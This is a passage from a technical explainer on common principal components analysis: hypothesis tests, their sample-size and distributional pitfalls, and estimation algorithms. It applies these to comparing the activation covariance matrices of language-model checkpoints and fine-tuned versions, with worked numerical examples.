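The disagreement is less important because, whichever rule we choose, most of the variation in skull shape and size lies along one common axis. In separate analyses of each group, the leading axis carries 93 to 96 per cent of the variance, and no two groups' leading axes are more than 4 degrees apart. It is a size axis, along which length, width and height all increase. The two minor axes differ more between groups. For example, the axes of least variance for the males of the two species are about 34 degrees apart. But the variances along the two minor axes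 are fairly similar, so these axes are unstable.

Phillips and Arnold found a similar conflict when they compared garter snakes from a coastal and an inland population on six scale traits. Using litter averages, the test of CPC against "unrelated" gave a statistic of 20.95 on 15 degrees of freedom (p = 0.14). But the test of CPC against CPC(4) gave 6.30 on 1 degree of freedom (p = 0.012), and AIC was lowest for CPC(4). Phillips and Arnold usually rely on the jump-up rule because it is the easiest to interpret, and suggest AIC when the goal is to estimate parameters. This seems sensible for comparing AI models too, if researchers choose the rule before they see the results.

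### What large samples do

The level a test selects also depends on the amount of data. Every chi-square value is proportional to the sample sizes, so doubling the vole samples with the same covariance matrices would have doubled every value. CPC against "unrelated" would have given 30.9 on nine degrees of freedom, and CPC(1) would have given 14.0 on six, above the threshold of 12.6. All three rules would then have selected "unrelated".

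A smaller example shows the effect more exactly. Suppose that two models each have two hidden units and variances of 4 and 1 along their axes, but that one model's axes are turned 20 degrees from the other's. Let both samples have the same n, and ignore sampling noise. By symmetry, the best common axes lie halfway, 10 degrees from each model's own. The variances along them are

4 cos² 10° + sin² 10° = 3.910 and 4 sin² 10° + cos² 10° = 1.090.

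Their product is 4.263, while the determinant of each covariance matrix is 4. The log of the ratio is 0.0637, and adding the terms for the two groups gives a statistic of about 0.127n. With one degree of freedom, the 5 per cent threshold is 3.84, so the test rejects common axes from n = 31 per group.

For any angle δ between the axes, and variances a and b along them, the statistic is

2n log( 1 + (a − b)² sin² δ / (4ab) ).

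If δ is 2 degrees, the test rejects once n reaches about 2,800. At n = 100,000, a small number of tokens for a language model, the statistic is about 137 and the p-value is practically zero. Yet the models have the same axes for most purposes, since the first common axis captures 3.999 of the 4 units of variance along each model's own leading axis.

The statistic depends on the ratio of the variances, not their size. With variances of 1,000 and 1, the statistic for the same 2-degree difference would exceed the threshold once n reaches 8. Multiplying both variances by a millionth would not change the statistic, so directions that contribute very little to a model's activations can determine the test's result.

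*Visualizing Tests for Equality of Covariance Matrices* (Friendly and Sigal, 2018) describes the same problem in the test of equality. In Fisher's measurements of three iris species, the first two principal components account for about 98 per cent of the variance, but the species differ more clearly in the shape of their variation along the last two, and these differences contribute to the rejection of equality. *Common Principal Components* reports that the CPC test also rejects common axes for the irises, with a chi-square of 63.9 on 12 degrees of freedom.

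Small samples have the opposite effect. Each hypothesis of similarity is a null hypothesis, so a study with too little data will tend to find similarity whether or not it exists. Phillips and Arnold acknowledge the cynical view that the selected level merely reflects the study's power. They think the method usually finds real similarities in practice, but also that with enough power any two sample matrices will probably differ in many respects. Studies of activations usually have that much power, because activation data are easy to collect in large amounts.

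### Other assumptions that activations break

The chi-square approximation assumes normally distributed data. Sample variances fluctuate more when a distribution has heavy tails, so the test rejects equality too often. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 3 for a normal distribution. At a kurtosis of 9, the sampling variance of an estimated variance is about four times what it would be for normal data. A nominal 5 per cent test of whether two variances are equal would then reject about a third of the time when they are equal. More data would not fix this, because the ratio stays near four as the sample grows.

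Even a very large chi-square can therefore be hard to interpret. In *Linear classification methods for multivariate repeated measures data* (2023), Box's test on two groups gave a chi-square of 1,789.9 on 36 degrees of freedom. The researchers noted that this might reflect non-normal data instead of unequal matrices, so they examined plots of the determinants and eigenvalues, which did indicate a difference. The RDocumentation page for *boxM*, a program for Box's test, mentions advice to ignore any result less extreme than p = 0.0001. But a stricter cut-off doesn't help much if heavy tails have inflated the statistic by an unknown factor. *Testing for Common Principal Components under Heterokurticity* (Hallin, Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2010) addresses the problem more directly, with tests of common axes for groups that may differ in kurtosis.

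Rows of activations are often not independent either. Tokens from one text share a topic, a style and much of their context, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand tokens from different texts. As an extreme case, suppose every row appears ten times. The covariance matrices stay practically the same, but nᵢ rises tenfold and so does the statistic. For the models with axes 2 degrees apart and n = 1,000, it would rise from 1.4, which is no evidence of a difference, to 13.7, which would look like strong evidence.

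The likelihood-ratio test also assumes that the groups are independent samples, but researchers commonly run the same texts through both checkpoints. The sampling errors of the two covariance matrices then partly cancel, which by itself makes the test reject too rarely. Dependence between tokens makes it reject too often, so when both are present the nominal p-value has no clear meaning.

Phillips and Arnold faced a similar problem because their data came from families of snakes, and siblings resemble each other. They subtracted each population's averages, moved whole families at random between the populations, and recalculated the statistic each time. This gave them a null distribution that preserved the family structure. The randomized statistics roughly followed a chi-square distribution, but with the wrong degrees of freedom.

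The same method works for texts. After centring each checkpoint's activations, we can exchange all the activations for a text between the two checkpoints, or leave them in place, according to a coin toss. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets when the labels of the checkpoints don't matter. (Shuffling the inputs to test whether models with different coordinates match is a separate procedure.)

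A randomization test is exact under the hypothesis that the checkpoint labels don't matter. That hypothesis is stronger than the CPC hypothesis because it implies that the two covariance matrices are equal on average, so it is false for checkpoints that share axes but have very different variances. A bootstrap may suit such checkpoints better. It first adjusts each checkpoint's data so that the covariance matrix fits the CPC model exactly, then draws whole texts with replacement. If both checkpoints received the same texts, each draw should take a text's activations from both.

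The likelihood-ratio tests also need covariance matrices of full rank. If some direction has zero variance, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. A group with no more rows than hidden units always has such a direction. IMSL's routine rejects singular matrices for maximum-likelihood estimation, and the R function described on RDocumentation requires more rows than variables in every group.

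Most language models have so many hidden units that Box's approximation can fail even with plenty of data. According to *Tests Sigmas*, a guide to statistical software, the approximation seems good with more than 20 observations per group and at most five groups and five variables. For two models with 4,096 hidden units each, the equality test has 8,390,656 degrees of freedom and the CPC test has 8,386,560.

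A chi-square variable with that many degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of about 4,100, or 0.05 per cent of its mean, so the approximation must be at least that accurate for the p-value to be useful. With 100,000 independent, normally distributed rows per group, Box's correction is about 2 per cent. Without it, the equality statistic for two samples from the same model would be, on average, more than 40 standard deviations too high, and the test would always reject. The correction removes most of this error, but only for normal data. The CPC test relies on the same kind of large-sample approximation.

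### Tests for many variables and partial agreement

*Inference for Spiked Eigenstructure under Generalized Covariance and Correlation Models* (2024) explains that when the number of variables is comparable to the number of samples, the sample covariance matrix no longer converges to the true one, and its eigenvectors (the sample axes) and eigenvalues can differ substantially from the true ones. Suppose, for example, that one axis has three times the variance of each of the others, with 4,096 units and 8,192 independent rows. Standard theory puts the sample's leading axis about 33 degrees from the true one. The leading axes of two such samples from the same model would typically be about 46 degrees apart.

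Several newer tests of equality avoid determinants. Dörnemann (2025), in *Two-Sample Covariance Inference in High-Dimensional Elliptical Models*, estimates the sum of the squared differences between the entries of two covariance matrices. The test is valid for elliptical distributions, which include the normal distribution and many with heavier tails, and it needs no fixed relation between the numbers of variables and samples. Shu and Zhu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Covariance Testing with Null-Preserving Transformations*, divide each difference by its standard error before squaring it, which suits cases where many entries differ slightly, and set the threshold by simulation. *A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions* (2025) combines an overall difference with differences between the leading eigenvalues. None of these tests helps much in determining whether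 two checkpoints have common axes but different variances, because covariance matrices with different variances are unequal whether or not they share axes.

For common axes, Tsukuda and Matsuura (2020), in *Limit theorem associated with Wishart matrices with application to hypothesis testing*, propose a test that works with fewer samples than variables. It uses the fact that two covariance matrices have common axes exactly when their products in both orders are equal. Their measure is

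θ = [tr(Σ₁Σ₁Σ₂Σ₂) − tr(Σ₁Σ₂Σ₁Σ₂)] / p,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals the sum of the squared entries of Σ₁Σ₂ − Σ₂Σ₁, divided by 2p. For the earlier matrices [5 3; 3 5] and [6 2; 2 3], the difference between the products is [0 −9; 9 0], so θ = 162/4 = 40.5. With common axes it is zero.

Tsukuda and Matsuura estimate θ without bias by splitting each sample into four parts and multiplying covariance matrices from different parts, whose errors are independent. The test could suit an analysis with one row per text and fewer texts than hidden units. Unlike the likelihood-ratio test, it gives the most weight to directions with large variance, which is probably an advantage for activations. But it compares only two groups and assumes normal data.

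*Testing Simultaneous Diagonalizability* (Xu, Düker and Matteson, 2021) also compares products in both orders, but its method doesn't require normal data. The method needs matrix estimates whose errors are approximately normal in large samples, and an estimate of the covariance matrix of those errors, which need not have full rank. The paper provides versions for two matrices, for several, and for a subset of common axes.

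In principle, this would let researchers account for dependent tokens by estimating the errors from whole texts, but the table of error covariances has p² rows and p² columns. With 4,096 units that is about 280 trillion entries, so researchers would first have to reduce the activations to perhaps a few dozen dimensions. Those dimensions are best chosen on separate data, because choosing them on the test data can influence the result.

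Often it is enough to test whether the matrices share a subspace. *Hypothesis testing for eigenspaces of covariance matrix* (Silin and Fan, 2020) reviews an older test by Schott, which adds up the m largest eigenvalues of each matrix and subtracts the m largest eigenvalues of their sum. The difference is zero if the leading subspaces coincide. In the example with axes 20 degrees apart and m = 1, each matrix has a leading eigenvalue of 4 and their sum has a leading eigenvalue of 7.82, so the difference is 4 + 4 − 7.82 = 0.18.

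Schott's test assumes a small, fixed number of variables. Silin and Fan report that the guarantees in most later work hold only when the number of samples far exceeds the cube of the number of variables, which is about 69 billion for 4,096 units. The guarantees for their own resampling test require far fewer samples in some settings and do not assume normal data or light tails. *Generalized Linear Spectral Statistics of High-dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices and Its Applications* (2024) tests eigenspaces when the numbers of variables and samples are similar.

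If two models share only part of their leading subspaces, we may want to know how many dimensions they share. *Anchor PCA* (2026) adapts another of Schott's tests to find this number. It represents each group's leading subspace by a projection matrix, which leaves vectors in the subspace unchanged and removes everything at right angles to it. The sum of the projection matrices of E groups has eigenvalue E for directions that lie in every subspace and smaller eigenvalues for the others. The method tests step by step how many directions the groups share. *Joint estimation of high-dimensional spiked covariance matrices via a partially shared subspace* (2026) counts the angles between two estimated subspaces that are small enough that the true angles could be zero. These methods seem better suited to fine-tuned models than a test of whether the models share every axis.

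### When to report an effect size

A p-value is useful when there are few rows and dimensions, the rows are independent, and the question is whether any difference exists. With one row per text, 200 texts per checkpoint and ten dimensions chosen in advance, the CPC test has 45 degrees of freedom, and a randomized version could be informative. With 100,000 tokens, the test result is mostly predictable, and the size of the difference matters more.

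Rejecting common axes is also weak evidence of how much structure two models share. Houle, Mezey and Galpern (2002), in *Interpretation of the Results of Common Principal Components Analyses*, simulated data from known causal factors and found that the method tends to underestimate shared structure. When two datasets differed in only one factor, the result was often "unrelated".

The algebra explains why. Suppose that fine-tuning adds one new source of variation, with variance c along a direction a of length one. The covariance matrix changes from Σ to Σ + caa′. If v was a principal axis with variance λ, then

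(Σ + caa′)v = λv + c(a′v)a.

The result is a multiple of v only if a is parallel to v or at right angles to it, so a new factor that overlaps a little with every axis turns them all. For instance, if a model has variances 8, 4 and 2 along its three hidden units, adding 0.1 to every entry of the covariance matrix increases the total variance by only about 2 per cent. No axis turns by as much as 4 degrees, but none stays exactly the same. With enough data, the CPC test would lead us to conclude that the original and changed models have no axes in common.

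Houle and colleagues also found the reverse error, in which CPC identified the same structure in datasets with different causes. So neither result directly shows whether two models have the same underlying factors.

A suitable effect size does not grow with the sample size. One option is the correlation that remains between scores on the common axes, which at any n is about 0.25 for the models with axes 20 degrees apart and about 0.03 for those 2 degrees apart. When only the leading subspace matters, Krzanowski's sum of squared cosines may be easier to interpret. Dividing the CPC statistic by the total number of rows also removes the dependence on sample size, but directions with tiny variance can still dominate it.

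Effect sizes also need a measure of sampling error. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, a study of eucalyptus trees, is a good example. It compares the genetic covariance matrices of mainland and island trees using the first two axes, which account for 96 per cent of the genetic variation. Krzanowski's sum was 1.78 out of a possible 2, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.32 to 1.94. The researchers also found no clear evidence that samples from different populations differed more than samples from the same one.

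To compare two checkpoints, researchers could get the interval by resampling whole texts with replacement, and the baseline by comparing two halves of the texts within one checkpoint. If the halves score 1.95 and the two checkpoints, run on different texts, score 1.94, the checkpoints' leading subspaces are practically the same, even if the p-value for the difference is 0.001.

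## Estimating common axes when the coordinates are shared

Testing for common axes requires an estimate of them, and in many comparisons the axes are the main result. Pooled PCA, the obvious method, takes the principal axes of the averaged covariance matrix, but it can fail even when the common principal components (CPC) model holds exactly. The earlier matrices [5 3; 3 5] and [5 −3; −3 5] share the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average, [5 0; 0 5], has the same variance in every direction, so pooled PCA can't identify the common axes. Estimating them requires a method that keeps the matrices separate.

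### The maximum-likelihood criterion

Suppose, as in the likelihood-ratio tests, that each group's data are normally distributed. Apart from constants, minus twice the log-likelihood of group i is

nᵢ [ log det Σᵢ + tr(Σᵢ⁻¹Sᵢ) ],

where Sᵢ is again the group's sample covariance matrix and nᵢ its number of rows minus one. Under the CPC model, Σᵢ = B Lᵢ B′. If bⱼ is the j-th common axis and λᵢⱼ is group i's variance along it, the expression becomes

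nᵢ sumⱼ [ log λᵢⱼ + bⱼ′Sᵢbⱼ / λᵢⱼ ].

For any given axes, the best value of λᵢⱼ is bⱼ′Sᵢbⱼ, the sample variance of group i along axis j. The second term then equals 1 for every axis and drops out. It remains to find the orthogonal matrix B that minimises

F(B) = sumᵢ nᵢ sumⱼ log(bⱼ′Sᵢbⱼ).

Rotating the axes doesn't change a group's total variance, but it changes the product of the variances along the axes. That product is smallest when the axes are the group's own principal axes. Minimising F therefore means looking for one set of axes that brings the product as close as possible to its minimum across all the groups. In the example, the product in both groups is 8 × 2 = 16 along the common axes and 5 × 5 = 25 along the units.

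At the minimum, a slight rotation of any two axes leaves F unchanged. Turning bⱼ towards bₘ by a small angle ε changes a group's variance along bⱼ by 2ε bⱼ′Sᵢbₘ, and its variance along bₘ by the same amount in the other direction. Dividing each change by the variance itself gives the change in its logarithm, so the condition for every pair of axes is

sumᵢ nᵢ (1/λᵢₘ − 1/λᵢⱼ) bⱼ′Sᵢbₘ = 0.

The last factor is the covariance between group i's scores on the two axes. It has to be zero when there is only one group, which is ordinary PCA. With several groups, only the weighted sum of these covariances has to be zero, so a positive covariance in one group can offset a negative one in another. A group gets little weight for a pair of axes if its variances along them are similar, and its overall scale cancels out.

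Like the likelihood-ratio tests, the method requires a covariance matrix of full rank in every group. Otherwise F has no minimum.

### The Flury–Gautschi algorithm

In general no formula solves these equations for more than one group. Flury and Gautschi published an iterative algorithm in 1986, which Browne and McNicholas (2013), in *Estimating Common Principal Components in High Dimensions*, call the most popular way to solve the problem. It works on two axes at a time:

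1. Start from any orthogonal matrix B, such as the units themselves.
2. Take two axes, bⱼ and bₘ, and compute each group's two-by-two covariance matrix along them.
3. Add up these small matrices with the weights nᵢ(1/λᵢₘ − 1/λᵢⱼ), and rotate the two axes onto the eigenvectors of the sum. The rotation changes the variances and so the weights, so repeat this step until the two axes stop moving.
4. Do the same for every other pair of axes. Rotating one pair disturbs the others, so go through all the pairs again until B stops changing.

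The matrices [5 3; 3 5] and [6 2; 2 3], from two groups with the same n, have no common axes. The leading axis is at 45 degrees from unit 1 in the first matrix and at 26.6 degrees in the second. The estimation starts with the axes along the units, where the first matrix has equal variances, 5 and 5, so its weight is zero. The second matrix, with variances of 6 and 3, therefore determines the first rotation alone, which moves the leading axis to 26.6 degrees. At that angle the first matrix has variances of 7.4 and 2.6, and its weight rises to 0.25, compared with 0.36 for the second. The next rotations move the axis to 34.9, 36.7 and 37.0 degrees, and it settles at 37.1. The scores on the two estimated axes still have a correlation of 0.20 in the first group and −0.23 in the second.

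The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of axes, from 10 for 5 axes to 1,225 for 50 and more than 8 million for 4,096. In simulations with five groups, Browne and McNicholas found that the algorithm took an average of 0.05 seconds with 5 variables, 4 seconds with 20 and 102 seconds with 50. They reported no time for 100 variables because the computation took too long. Even on today's faster computers, the original algorithm is unlikely to be practical for a language model's full hidden layer.

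### Faster algorithms and other criteria

Browne and McNicholas keep the likelihood criterion but update all the axes together. Holding the variances λᵢⱼ fixed, they replace the criterion with a simpler function that equals it at the current axes and is never below it. One singular value decomposition finds the axes that minimize this function, and these do at least as well as the current axes under the original criterion. Repeating this gives a majorization-minimization algorithm. The best version took 2.3 seconds with 50 variables and 12.8 seconds with 100. At 50 variables, the Flury–Gautschi algorithm always reached the lowest value of the criterion, but the faster method came within 0.02 per cent of that value on average.

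Often only the leading axes matter. Trendafilov's stepwise method, published in 2010, finds them one at a time, as ordinary PCA does. For a single axis b of length one, the likelihood condition is

sumᵢ nᵢ Sᵢb / (b′Sᵢb) = N b,

where N is the total of the nᵢ. The method multiplies the current b by the weighted sum of covariance matrices on the left, removes any component along the axes already found, rescales the result to length one, updates the weights and repeats. Each step is cheap, even with thousands of units, and the researcher can stop after ten axes. The Flury–Gautschi algorithm has to estimate every axis and returns them in no particular order.

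The stepwise method works well if the same axes carry most of the variance in every group. Otherwise, it can miss common axes. For the pair [5 3; 3 5] and [5 −3; −3 5], it moves away from the common axes and settles on one of the units, where both groups have a variance of 5. The scores on the two units have a correlation of 0.6 in the first group and −0.6 in the second, so these axes are the worst choice by the likelihood criterion. A researcher who suspects that two models rank the same axes differently should fit all the axes in a reduced space.

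Least-squares joint diagonalization instead minimises the sum of the squared covariances between scores on different axes, weighting each group by nᵢ. It doesn't assume normal data or require full-rank matrices, but it gives more weight to groups with high variance. For the matrices [5 3; 3 5] and [6 2; 2 3] it puts the leading axis at 37.7 degrees, compared with 37.1 for maximum likelihood and 36.7 for pooled PCA.

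The choice between maximum-likelihood and least-squares axes matters more when the groups differ more. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) computes both sets of axes for Fisher's irises. The maximum-likelihood axes gave a CPC statistic of 65.2 and a least-squares misfit of 1.464, and the least-squares axes gave 73.5 and 1.401. Each method does better by its own criterion, but the least-squares axes raise the CPC statistic by 13 per cent, while the maximum-likelihood axes raise the misfit by less than 5 per cent. The maximum-likelihood axes are therefore the better choice for reporting the likelihood-ratio test.

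### Sharing some axes or only a subspace

In the partial model CPC(q), let C be a matrix whose columns span the dimensions outside the q common axes. Since each group is free to choose its own axes there, its covariance matrix C′SᵢC fits perfectly, and the likelihood criterion becomes

sumᵢ nᵢ [ sumⱼ log(bⱼ′Sᵢbⱼ) + log det(C′SᵢC) ],

where j runs over the q common axes. The criterion no longer penalises correlations among the remaining dimensions. It still penalises correlations between the common axes, and between the common axes and everything else.

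The common-subspace model replaces the sum over j with log det(B′SᵢB), because the columns of B only have to span the shared subspace. Misfit then comes only from correlations between that subspace and the remaining directions.

Franks and Hoff (2018), in *Shared Subspace Models for Multi-Group Covariance Estimation*, add an assumption that makes the common-subspace model usable with far more variables than rows. Their model is

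Σᵢ = V Ψᵢ V′ + σᵢ² I,

where the s columns of V span the shared subspace, Ψᵢ is group i's own covariance matrix inside it, and I is the identity matrix. Outside the subspace, each group has only noise of equal variance σᵢ² in every direction. The fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. Given the subspace, it estimates each group's covariance inside and its noise outside, and given these estimates it improves the subspace. The cost depends mainly on s, so Franks and Hoff could apply the model to the activity of more than 3,000 genes in groups of fewer than 100 leukaemia patients.

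The measure of fit is the ratio of a group's variance in the shared subspace to its variance in the best subspace of the same size for that group alone, after a correction for noise. A ratio near 1 means that the shared subspace suits the group. In one simulation, ten groups of 200-dimensional data each had two strong axes in random directions. The ratio was well below 1 for some groups with five shared dimensions, but close to 1 for every group with twenty, which is enough to hold all the groups' axes.

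Another simulation measured the average error of the estimated covariance matrices. When the groups had a two-dimensional subspace in common, the error was 0.8 with the shared-subspace model and 3.0 with separate estimates. When they had nothing in common, the error was 7.1 with the shared model and still 3.0 with separate estimates. Assuming that all the matrices were equal gave an error of 138. Assuming a shared subspace thus seems fairly safe, though it can increase the error. The model also assumes equal noise in all other directions, which is harder to defend for hidden layers because their smaller principal components usually have very unequal variances.

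### Axes that are similar but not identical

*A hierarchical eigenmodel for pooled covariance estimation* drops the requirement that anything be shared exactly. It treats each group's axes as a random draw from a distribution around a central set of axes. If v₁ to vₚ are the central axes and u₁ to uₚ are a group's own, the probability density is proportional to

exp( sumⱼ sumₘ aⱼcₘ (vⱼ′uₘ)² ).

The squared term is the squared cosine of the angle between a central axis and one of the group's axes. Large weights aⱼ and cⱼ keep the group's j-th axis close to the central one. If two consecutive weights are equal, the groups can differ freely within the plane of those two axes, so the model can also represent common subspaces. A simulation algorithm estimates the weights, the central axes and each group's axes together. For groups with few rows, the estimated axes are closer to the central axes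 than estimates from their own data alone would be.

The example in the paper is again vole skulls, this time with four measurements, for which Flury had proposed one common axis. The average squared cosine between the groups' axes and the pooled axes was 0.98 for the first axis and 0.85, 0.86 and 0.96 for the others. Data simulated from the hierarchical model showed about the same range of agreement, while data simulated from a model with one common axis reproduced the agreement on the first axis but showed too little on the others. Proposing only one common axis therefore understated how much the groups shared, since their other axes were also similar, though not equal.

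The same is probably true of most checkpoints of one model. But the algorithm has to sample whole orthogonal matrices, so researchers would first need to reduce the activations to a small number of dimensions. The statistical model also treats the groups as interchangeable draws around one centre, which suits several fine-tuned versions of a base model better than a sequence of checkpoints. Its main advantage is that estimates for small groups can draw on data from the other groups, which matters little when every group has 100,000 rows.

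### Multi-context PCA

All the models so far use axes at right angles, so a single new source of variation can turn every axis, as in the earlier fine-tuning example.

Multi-context PCA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, avoids this because its model, Σᵢ = A Bᵢ A′, allows the axes to be at any angle to each other. The diagonal entries of Bᵢ are group i's loadings, which can be zero but not negative. An axis can therefore belong to one group, several or all of them, and the researcher doesn't need to specify which.

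Suppose that one group has covariance matrix [8 0 0; 0 4 0; 0 0 0], and that a second group has the same sources of variation plus a new one, with variance 3 along (1, 1, 1)/√3. The second covariance matrix is then [9 1 1; 1 5 1; 1 1 1]. The two matrices have no full set of common axes, but multi-context PCA can describe them with three axes:

| Axis | Loading in group 1 | Loading in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
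| (1, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 3 |

The description is useful only if it is unique. A single covariance matrix can be written as a sum of non-orthogonal axes in infinitely many ways, which is why ordinary PCA needs right angles. For several matrices, Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the axes are linearly independent and no two of them have proportional loadings across the groups. In the example, the first two axes have proportional loadings, (8, 8) and (4, 4), so the data determine the third axis but only the plane spanned by the first two. If the first axis's loading in group 2 were 6 instead of 8, all three axes would be unique.

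A loading also differs from a variance along a common principal axis. Group 1 has a loading of zero on the third axis, yet its variance in that direction is (8 + 4)/3 = 4, because the first two axes aren't orthogonal to it. A zero loading means only that the axis isn't needed to explain the group's covariance matrix.

To fit the model, Wang and colleagues stack the covariance matrices into a three-way table, or tensor, with one layer per group. Each axis and its loadings form one simple component of the tensor, and the algorithm seeks the r components whose sum is closest to the tensor by squared error. It first finds the space that contains the components, then extracts them one by one with a version of the power method, and finally calculates the loadings by least squares without allowing negative values. The researcher chooses r, the number of axes. Wang and colleagues usually take the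 largest r for which repeated runs from random starting points give consistent axes.

They compared the algorithm with 12 other methods on simulated data with 100 variables, 50 groups of 1,000 rows each, and 60 true axes, each present in about a fifth of the groups. Only the new algorithm and two others were both accurate and reliable, and those two were 30 and 300 times slower. A nonlinear least-squares method was accurate on average, but its results depended on its starting point. In a second simulation with orthogonal axes, the new algorithm was still among the fastest and most accurate. Because the simulated data came from the model itself, these results don't show how often real groups have this structure.

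The study of the word "human" is a more realistic test. Wang and colleagues fitted ten axes to 768-dimensional vectors from the last hidden layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. Most of the axes appeared only in science or only in fiction and lasted over several periods, but two appeared in both. One was the species-versus-citizens axis described earlier. The other ran from sentences that question human nature to sentences that take it for granted, and it had high loadings in fiction before it did in science. PCA of the science sentences, the fiction sentences or all of them together produced no equivalent of either axis.

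Wang and colleagues interpret the sequence as a debate that moved from fiction to science and back. The highest-scoring work on the species axis is Thomas Huxley's 1859 article on *On the Origin of Species*, which gives this interpretation some support. But the researchers named the axes by reading the most extreme sentences and assigned texts to science or fiction by catalogue keywords. With ten axes and about as many groups, some loadings will rise and fall in a suggestive order by chance. The study shows that the method can find axes that pooled PCA misses, but the historical account remains a hypothesis.

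### Common axes inside a neural network

Chen and Seghouane use common axes to train a network rather than analyse one. Their problem is domain generalization, in which a classifier is trained on several kinds of images, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then classify a kind that was not in its training data, such as sketches. They treat each kind as a group and push the network towards representing all the groups with common axes.

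Their Common Principal Component Network (CPCNet) reduces the features of a standard image network to 256 dimensions and computes a covariance matrix for each domain in the current batch. Three further layers each perform one step of gradient descent on the likelihood criterion F. To keep B orthogonal, they write it as

B = (I − K/2)(I + K/2)⁻¹,

where K is a matrix with K′ = −K, which makes B orthogonal whatever the values in K. The training objective adds a penalty for covariances that remain between scores on different axes. Two small networks then use the scores to rescale and shift the original features before classification.

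Gradient descent works for estimating common axes. On the iris data, it reached the same likelihood statistic as the classical algorithm, 65.2142. The estimates are much less reliable within the image classifier, because a batch contains only 32 images per domain and each 256 × 256 covariance matrix therefore has a rank of at most 31. Chen and Seghouane add a small constant to prevent division by zero. They also offer a version called PP-CPCNet, which avoids covariance matrices and searches for axes along which the data are widely spread.

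They tested both versions on four benchmarks, using a ResNet-50 image network. The baseline is the same network with ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Baseline | CPCNet | PP-CPCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| VLCS | 74.5 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| OfficeHome | 67.1 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 49.0 | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Average | 68.7 | 69.5 | 69.2 |

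The average gain is 0.8 points, and accuracy fell on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera photographs. Chen and Seghouane chose the settings for CPCNet from 24 combinations, and 69.5 was the highest average. The mean of all 24 is 68.8, almost the same as the baseline, so much of the gain may come from picking the best result. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the common axes from that of the extra layers, because the baseline has neither. Chen and Seghouane describe the improvements over existing methods as modest in some settings.

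Even a large gain would provide little information about comparing models, because the groups are kinds of images inside a single network. The training objective also rewards common axes, so finding them after training is no evidence that networks develop them without such a reward.

### Fitting the model in practice

Most hidden layers have too many units for these methods, so the first step is to reduce the number of dimensions. For example, Wang and colleagues used pooled PCA to reduce the gene activity of 10,509 tumours of 30 types to 400 principal components, then computed a covariance matrix for each type in the reduced space. However, pooled PCA can discard a direction that matters in only one group. It is safer to take the leading axes of each group separately and keep the space that they span together. With five checkpoints and 20 axes from each, this space has at most 100 dimensions.

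Any reduction in dimensions can also make the groups look more alike than they are. If only one dimension remains, all groups automatically have a common axis. If more remain, the analysis still can't detect correlations between the directions kept and those discarded. It is therefore worth reporting how much of each group's variance the reduced space contains, and repeating the analysis with twice as many dimensions.

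The next step is to decide how much the groups might share:

| Expected structure | Suitable model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Same axes, different variances | Full CPC | Requires more rows than dimensions; slow in high dimensions |
| Same leading axes, in roughly the same order | Stepwise CPC | Can miss axes that the groups rank differently |
| A few common axes | CPC(q) | The researcher must choose q |
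| Same subspace, different axes within it | Common subspace, or Franks and Hoff's model | The latter assumes equal noise in all other directions |
| Similar but unequal axes | Hierarchical model | Practical only in few dimensions |
| Axes that belong to some of the groups | Multi-context PCA | Can't separate axes with proportional loadings |

If researchers have no clear expectation, full CPC in a reduced space is a reasonable start, because its errors are easy to inspect. The algorithm may stop at a local minimum, so researchers should run it from several starting points and keep the solution with the lowest value of F. They can then order the axes by the share of variance each one explains, averaged across groups.

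The last step is to compute B′SᵢB for every group and convert it to a correlation matrix. If the model fits, the off-diagonal correlations are all close to zero. If one axis is uncorrelated with the others in every group while the others are correlated among themselves, CPC(1) is a better description. Correlations confined to the same block of axes in every group suggest a common subspace, and correlations in only one group suggest that this group doesn't belong with the rest.

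The CPC statistic for the iris data, 65.2, does not show that roughly half of it comes from one correlation in one species. In the matrices that Chen and Seghouane publish, this species has variances of about 0.15 and 0.13 along the first two common axes and a covariance of 0.10, so the correlation is about 0.7. The corresponding correlations in the other two species are close to zero. They differ because the likelihood weights the species unequally. The first species has similar variances along the two axes, so its weight for this pair, 1/0.13 − 1/0.15, is only about 1, while the other species have weights of about 15 and 11. The estimated axes in this plane are therefore almost entirely those of the other two species.

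## Comparing checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of one model

Researchers can apply CPCA almost unchanged to the checkpoints of one training run, or to a base model and its fine-tuned versions, because these models share coordinates. No published study appears to have run Flury's tests on several checkpoints or models. The procedure below therefore combines the classical method with precautions from related work.

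### A procedure for checkpoints

1. Run the same prompts through every checkpoint and record the activations of one layer at the same token position. Using the same prompts removes one source of difference between the covariance matrices.
2. Centre each checkpoint's activations on their own average and compute one covariance matrix per checkpoint. Keep the averages and compare them separately.
3. Reduce all the checkpoints to the same few dozen dimensions and estimate the common axes there, for example with the Flury–Gautschi algorithm.
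4. For each checkpoint, compute the variance along every common axis and the correlations between scores on different axes.
5. Compare two random halves of the prompts within a single checkpoint, to see how much these numbers vary by chance.

Suppose that three successive checkpoints have the covariance matrices [8 0 0; 0 4 0; 0 0 2], [8 0 0; 0 6 0; 0 0 2] and [8 0 0; 0 6 1.5; 0 1.5 3]. The first two have common axes, which lie along the units:

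| Checkpoint | Variance, axis 1 | Variance, axis 2 | Variance, axis 3 | Correlation between axes 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0.35 |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the variance along axis 2 rises by half, but the axes stay the same. At checkpoint 3, axes 2 and 3 are no longer common, although the plane they span still is. If every variance had risen by the same factor, the model might simply have larger activations, a difference in scale that normalisation can remove.

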